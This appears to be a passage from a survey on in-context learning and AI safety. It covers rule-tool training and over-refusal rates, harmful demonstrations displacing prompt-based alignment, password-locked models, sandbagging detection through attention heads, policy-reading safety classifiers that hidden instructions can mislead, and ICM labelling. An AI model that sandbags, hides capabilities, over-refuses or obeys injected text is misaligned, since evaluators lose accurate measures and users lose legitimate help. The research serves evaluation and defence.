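During reinforcement learning, the model came to rely too heavily on the rules. A penalty of just 0.1 for consulting them on sensitive requests made it stop doing so within 50 training steps. The researchers instead gave more weight to whichever choice was rarer among the model's attempts at a request. Before normalisation and limits, the weight is:

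> weight ∝ 1 / √(number of attempts that made the same choice)

If 12 of 16 attempts consulted the rules, each of the other four would count about 1.7 times as much as each of those 12. On Qwen3-4B, this method had an average general reasoning score of 79.1%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its over-refusal rate was also higher, at 6.0% compared with 4.4%.

The table gives average rates of safe replies to harmful requests and of over-refusal for two of the three model sizes tested. STAR-1 is a training set of distilled reasoning about safety rules.

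| Method | Qwen3-4B: safe | Over-refusal | Qwen3-14B: safe | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 65.7% | 6.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| One-sentence reminder | 77.9% | 12.5% | 88.7% | 14.4% |
| Training on STAR-1 | 90.2% | 22.0% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| Rule tool, no training | 92.8% | 23.4% | 97.7% | 28.4% |
| Rule tool, imitation only | 96.0% | 16.3% | 97.6% | 17.0% |
| Rule tool, full training | 98.9% | 6.0% | 98.6% | 5.8% |

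Context alone made the models much safer, but they refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. After full training, they appear to be safer without refusing more harmless requests on average. However, the 4B model improved on only one of the five over-refusal tests, OR-Bench-Hard, where its refusal rate fell from 19.8% to 6.0%. It refused more often than the untrained model on the other four, including XSTest, where the rate rose from 3.2% to 7.6%. The harmless training requests came from the same collection as OR-Bench-Hard, which probably explains much of the difference. The same guard model supplied rewards in training and graded the tests, so the trained models may have learned its particular biases.

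To test the case against distillation more directly, Wang and colleagues rewrote their training examples so that the model appeared to recall the rules from memory instead of looking them up. After the same two stages of training, that model had the lowest general reasoning score of the four versions. This supports keeping the rules outside the weights, but the full method didn't improve general reasoning either. On Qwen3-14B, it averaged 83.0%, compared with 84.9% for the untrained model with the rule tool.

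### Whether later context can displace the alignment

The main objection to aligning a base model with a fixed prompt such as URIAL is that later text can override whatever alignment the prompt provided. The prompt is only a small part of what the model reads in a long conversation, and a base model has no safety training to fall back on if the prompt stops working.

URIAL's scores probably drop on follow-up questions mainly because its prompt never shows a second answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to include follow-ups, the second-answer score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The drop is therefore weak evidence of displacement. Stronger evidence of it comes from the previous section, where harmful demonstrations often overcame the safe examples in Vicuna's prompt, even though Vicuna had been tuned as an assistant.

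Later context can displace alignment from training as well as alignment from earlier context. In the simple Bayesian account, safety training and safe examples both improve the odds of a safe reply. Suppose three safe examples multiply those odds by 27. Three equally strong harmful examples would cancel that gain, and they would also cancel the same gain if training had produced it by changing the prior. On this account, alignment in the weights is more durable than alignment from context only if training provides a larger factor or makes harmful behaviour harder to learn from examples.

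Alignment in the weights has some further advantages in practice. Recent text tends to influence a model more than a prompt at the start of a long conversation does. A product may also drop the oldest text when the context window is full. A developer who controls the service can prevent some of this by keeping the safe examples permanently in the prompt or repeating them near the end.

A self-check or safety analysis that the model writes itself avoids the problem of position because it comes after the user's message. A rule tool can also supply a fresh copy of the rules that the user could not have altered. But the model still reads the attacker's text before it writes the analysis or decides whether to look anything up, so an attack can target that decision. RAPO and Adaptive Safe Context Learning both train the decision into the weights, which makes them hybrids. The context supplies the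 judgement or the rules, and training makes the model more likely to use them.

Researchers could measure how much more resistance to harmful context a model gets from tuning its weights than from a safety prompt. They would start with a tuned model and a prompted base model that both refuse plain harmful requests equally often, add the same harmful demonstrations to each model's context, and compare how quickly refusals decline. If the refusal rates declined equally quickly, training would have provided no more resistance than the prompt did.

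## Using examples to test and monitor models

Evaluators also add examples to prompts to find out what a model can do. Without them, a model may score badly because it misreads the task or answers in the wrong form, even though it has the ability being tested. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of a capability during testing. Elicitation matters most for dangerous capabilities, since a developer may release a model because of a low score.

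*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that evaluators should aim for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, using methods such as better prompts, fine-tuning and extra computing time. Glazunov and Brand, whom it cites, improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with software tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. But further improvement is always possible, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop.

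### Models that hide a capability

A few-shot test is least informative when the model ignores the examples. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers therefore knew the ability was present and could check whether an evaluator without the password would find it.

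They define their terms informally. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. If the capability is translating French words, for example, the prompt may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that reveals it.

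The main experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. Few-shot prompting did not unlock them. On the mathematics problems, prompts with up to ten worked examples raised the score only if they also contained the password. On MMLU, every training prompt included one correctly answered question, and the model still learned to answer badly without the password.

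Fine-tuning worked far better. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The comparison puts few-shot prompting at a disadvantage, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to respond to the password and disregard other prompts. They consider the models a poor fit for judging methods that rely on prompts. The result shows that a few-shot test can miss an ability completely, but not how often this happens with ordinary models. A model that has only misunderstood the task may need just one or two examples to perform it.

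Fine-tuning can also understate an ability if the demonstrations are poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on solutions from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the locked models did better than Llama but often far worse than they could with the password. The researchers argue that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worse for a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of any human or model available to provide demonstrations.

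Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's better attempts. This method recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and on explaining errors, as long as the locked model sometimes answered well by chance. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because there were then too few correct solutions to reinforce.

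The locks may have been unusually easy to remove. In a toy task, models that learned the password from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned it through fine-tuning. A real model might also hide an ability in a more complicated way than checking for a password.

### Looking for suppression inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's internals could look there for signs of sandbagging instead of searching for a better prompt. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied it in four open models with 20 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 400 MMLU questions under two prompts. One asked for correct answers, and the other gave the model an incentive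 to answer wrongly.

For each prompt, the researchers treated two attention heads as linked if their outputs varied together strongly across the questions. They then sorted the heads into groups whose members had many links to each other. During sandbagging, heads had fewer links within their own group with all four sorting methods. The average loss was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of all the links a head could have, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

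Next, they switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This restored more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads did on average, and lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points. The links therefore help locate components that contribute to sandbagging.

An evaluator would have trouble using this method on a model that is secretly sandbagging, because choosing the heads requires recordings of both honest and dishonest answers. Someone who already has a prompt that produces honest answers doesn't need to switch anything off. The method would be more useful if heads identified on a harmless subject also restored performance on a dangerous one. Sandbagging on instruction may also differ internally from sandbagging that a model begins without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues note that Meinke and colleagues have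 observed the latter in controlled settings.

### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Developers often use a second model to check a deployed model's conversations for harmful content. Such a classifier traditionally enforces one fixed policy, so a company that wants different rules has to retrain it. Meta's Llama Guard instead takes the policy in its prompt (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). It is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then output "safe" or "unsafe" and any categories violated.

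A classifier trained on one policy could memorise it and ignore the list. To prevent this, the researchers randomly removed categories from the prompts. If they removed every category that a conversation violated, they changed its correct label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering of the categories, so the model could not rely on a category always having the same number.

They then tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. The few-shot version had two to four examples per category, including harmless ones that were easy to mistake for violations. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which measure how well a classifier finds unsafe prompts without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

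| Classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its original policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation tool | 0.856 |

When given examples, Llama Guard outperformed OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's own data without retraining. Providing examples appears to have helped more than providing the categories alone. However, it is unclear how fully the version without examples described each category, so better descriptions may account for part of the gain.

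More recent classifiers rely more on the written policy. Policies can be long, and the classifier has to determine which clauses apply. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers that reason before deciding did 3–4% better on unfamiliar policies than those that don't. The benefit was smaller when the new policy overlapped with categories the classifiers already covered.

Reasoning takes time, though, and a classifier may have to approve every message before the user sees it. *LPG* (2026) found that classifiers that write out their reasoning are more than ten times slower, and proposed doing the reasoning in the model's internal states instead. *Jev-Guard* (2026) picks the relevant policy from a tree of editable policies, then applies it. It classified 93.72% of 7,033 cases correctly, and the two steps together took 240 milliseconds on average.

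A classifier can achieve high accuracy without using the policy, because many requests are harmful under almost any policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter measure for image classifiers. It pairs the same image with two policies that require different decisions, and counts the pair as correct only if the classifier gets both right. For example, a photograph of a hunting rifle might be acceptable to a sports shop but not to a children's website. A classifier that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times, so it would get half of the individual decisions right but none of the pairs.

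*ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that a label alone does not show whether a classifier applied the policy correctly, and trains its classifier to write an explanation before its decision. But another model writes the training explanations after seeing the right answer. A filter removes explanations that do not support the decision or have little basis in the policy. The classifier might still learn to write convincing justifications that have little to do with how it decides.

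Developers have begun to check the actions of agents in the same way. The benchmark in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) contains 59,997 pairs, each with a policy and a record of an agent's actions, and a classifier must decide whether the agent broke the policy. The records and conversations a classifier checks may contain an attacker's text. Inan and colleagues warn that hidden instructions could alter or bypass Llama Guard's intended use. A classifier that adapts readily to its prompt may therefore also be easier to mislead.

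### Labelling without human answers

Fine-tuning and few-shot tests normally need correct answers, which people may be unable to supply for tasks that models do better than people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) proposes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which gets the answers from the model itself. ICM searches for a set of labels that do not contradict each other and that a base model can predict from one another in context.

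ICM gives every set of labelled examples D a score:

> U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i) − Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

Here xᵢ is a question or claim and yᵢ is its label. P is the probability that the model assigns to that label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. The first sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model has learned. In the second sum, c(i, j) is 1 if yᵢ and yⱼ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the balance between the two sums.

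Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labelling all four "true" would follow a simple pattern but be contradictory. Labelling only the claims that favour honesty and correct code "true" is consistent and fits the model's understanding of "harmless". Reversing those four labels is also consistent, so the method depends on the model assigning the reversed labels a lower probability.

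Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label. Examples with a logical connection to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading all the other labelled examples.
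4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T), where T gradually decreases.

The search sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, which helps it escape from a poor starting point. With the published settings, at the first step it has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5, but after 1,000 steps the chance is only about 2%.

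The separate repair in the fourth step is necessary because the score alone leaves many contradictions. This is probably because the penalty for each contradiction is small. With α at 50, a contradiction lowers the score by only 2 if the sum counts the pair in both orders, while raising the model's probability for a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 increases the score by more than 2.

The finished labels can serve as demonstrations in a long prompt or as data for fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except for helpfulness, where each came from a single human annotator.

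| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Identifying true claims | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

With no examples and no fine-tuning, the base models scored only about 48%, 60% and 50% on the first three tasks. ICM uses no outside answers, so most of the improvement must come from knowledge the models already had, and a test without examples would have missed that knowledge. Five human annotators averaged an estimated 60% on the last task, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability either.

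To test whether the model simply tolerates some label errors, Wen and colleagues made a set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random. The random errors led to clearly worse results in long prompts, so ICM's mistakes seem to fit the model's own concept of the task. This is useful for elicitation, but it also calls for caution because people could find such systematic mistakes hard to notice.

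*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain why labels produced without outside answers can work. It treats coherence, the joint probability of a model's behaviours, as a preference for simple explanations. Labels with high joint probability under the base model can be described briefly in terms of what the model has already learned. Choosing labels for coherence should therefore work well when the right answers fit the model's existing concepts.

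Wen and colleagues tested ICM on poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in what the model had learned about good poetry pointed to that rule. The same limitation applies to any standard that a developer holds but the model does not associate with the task, which is why Wen and colleagues still want people to check how a model interprets its instructions.

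ICM also has more technical weaknesses. Without the rule against contradictions, it almost always gave every helpfulness comparison the same label. On truthfulness, it did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, though not with a 70-billion-parameter one. All the labelled examples have to fit in the prompt, which rules out large collections of long conversations.

A version for larger datasets avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on most of the labels and having them predict the rest. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies during reinforcement learning) on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety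 and worse on mathematics and coding. This is the most practical result of the work, but this version does not use in-context learning, so the result is not evidence about it.

With Claude 4 Sonnet, learning from 5,000 human labels still produced the better reward model. That reward model was 66% accurate on two difficult sets of comparisons, while most of the others were close to chance. ICM can bring out what a model already knows, but good outside labels can add knowledge the model lacks.

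### What a failed few-shot test shows

Suppose an evaluator gives a model five worked examples of a dangerous task, and the model fails every new case. This is direct evidence about prompts like those in the test, which is useful if the product never allows longer ones. It is much weaker evidence about a model that may later read hundreds of examples, because the failure has several possible explanations, which imply different results when the model sees more examples.

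The model may have the ability but need more examples before using it. As an earlier section explained, behaviour can change abruptly as demonstrations accumulate, so performance that stays flat from one to five examples could still rise sharply with more. Or the model may disregard examples altogether, as the password-locked models did. Those tests stopped at ten examples, so they do not show whether hundreds would have unlocked the models.

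Alternatively, the model may lack the ability but be able to learn it from the prompt. In the poem experiment, the model could not guess the rule about the sun without labels, but a few dozen correctly labelled pairs might well have taught it. The same could be true of a dangerous task if the model lacks only a simple rule or a body of facts that fits in the context window.

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately define possessing a capability in a way that excludes prompts that teach it. This is sensible for finding out what a model already knows, but an attacker can put teaching material, such as a dictionary, in the prompt. Whichever definition of capability the evaluator prefers, a safety test therefore also has to cover what the model can do with material that users, web pages or an agent's own log might supply.

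A successful test is easier to interpret when it uses few examples. If a model can perform a complex task after seeing five examples that plainly do not contain the necessary knowledge, it must have had most of that knowledge already. With five hundred examples, an evaluator can no longer be sure how much of the knowledge the model already had. This uncertainty may not matter for a decision about release if users can supply the same five hundred examples.

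When a model fails at a task with few-shot prompting, fine-tuning it on a few good demonstrations is a useful second test. Greenblatt and colleagues argue, citing Mosbach and colleagues, that fine-tuning very rarely needs more examples than few-shot prompting to reach the same performance. If fine-tuning also fails, the evidence that the model lacks the ability is considerably stronger, though not conclusive, because the demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do, and a long prompt could contain information that the demonstrations lack.

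Evaluators can also test the longest contexts a product will accept, using the kinds of material it is likely to read. This costs more, and they cannot try every combination of documents and examples. They can at least report the number and type of examples, the prompt lengths and whether they also tried fine-tuning. A developer who later extends the context window will then know that the old result may no longer apply.
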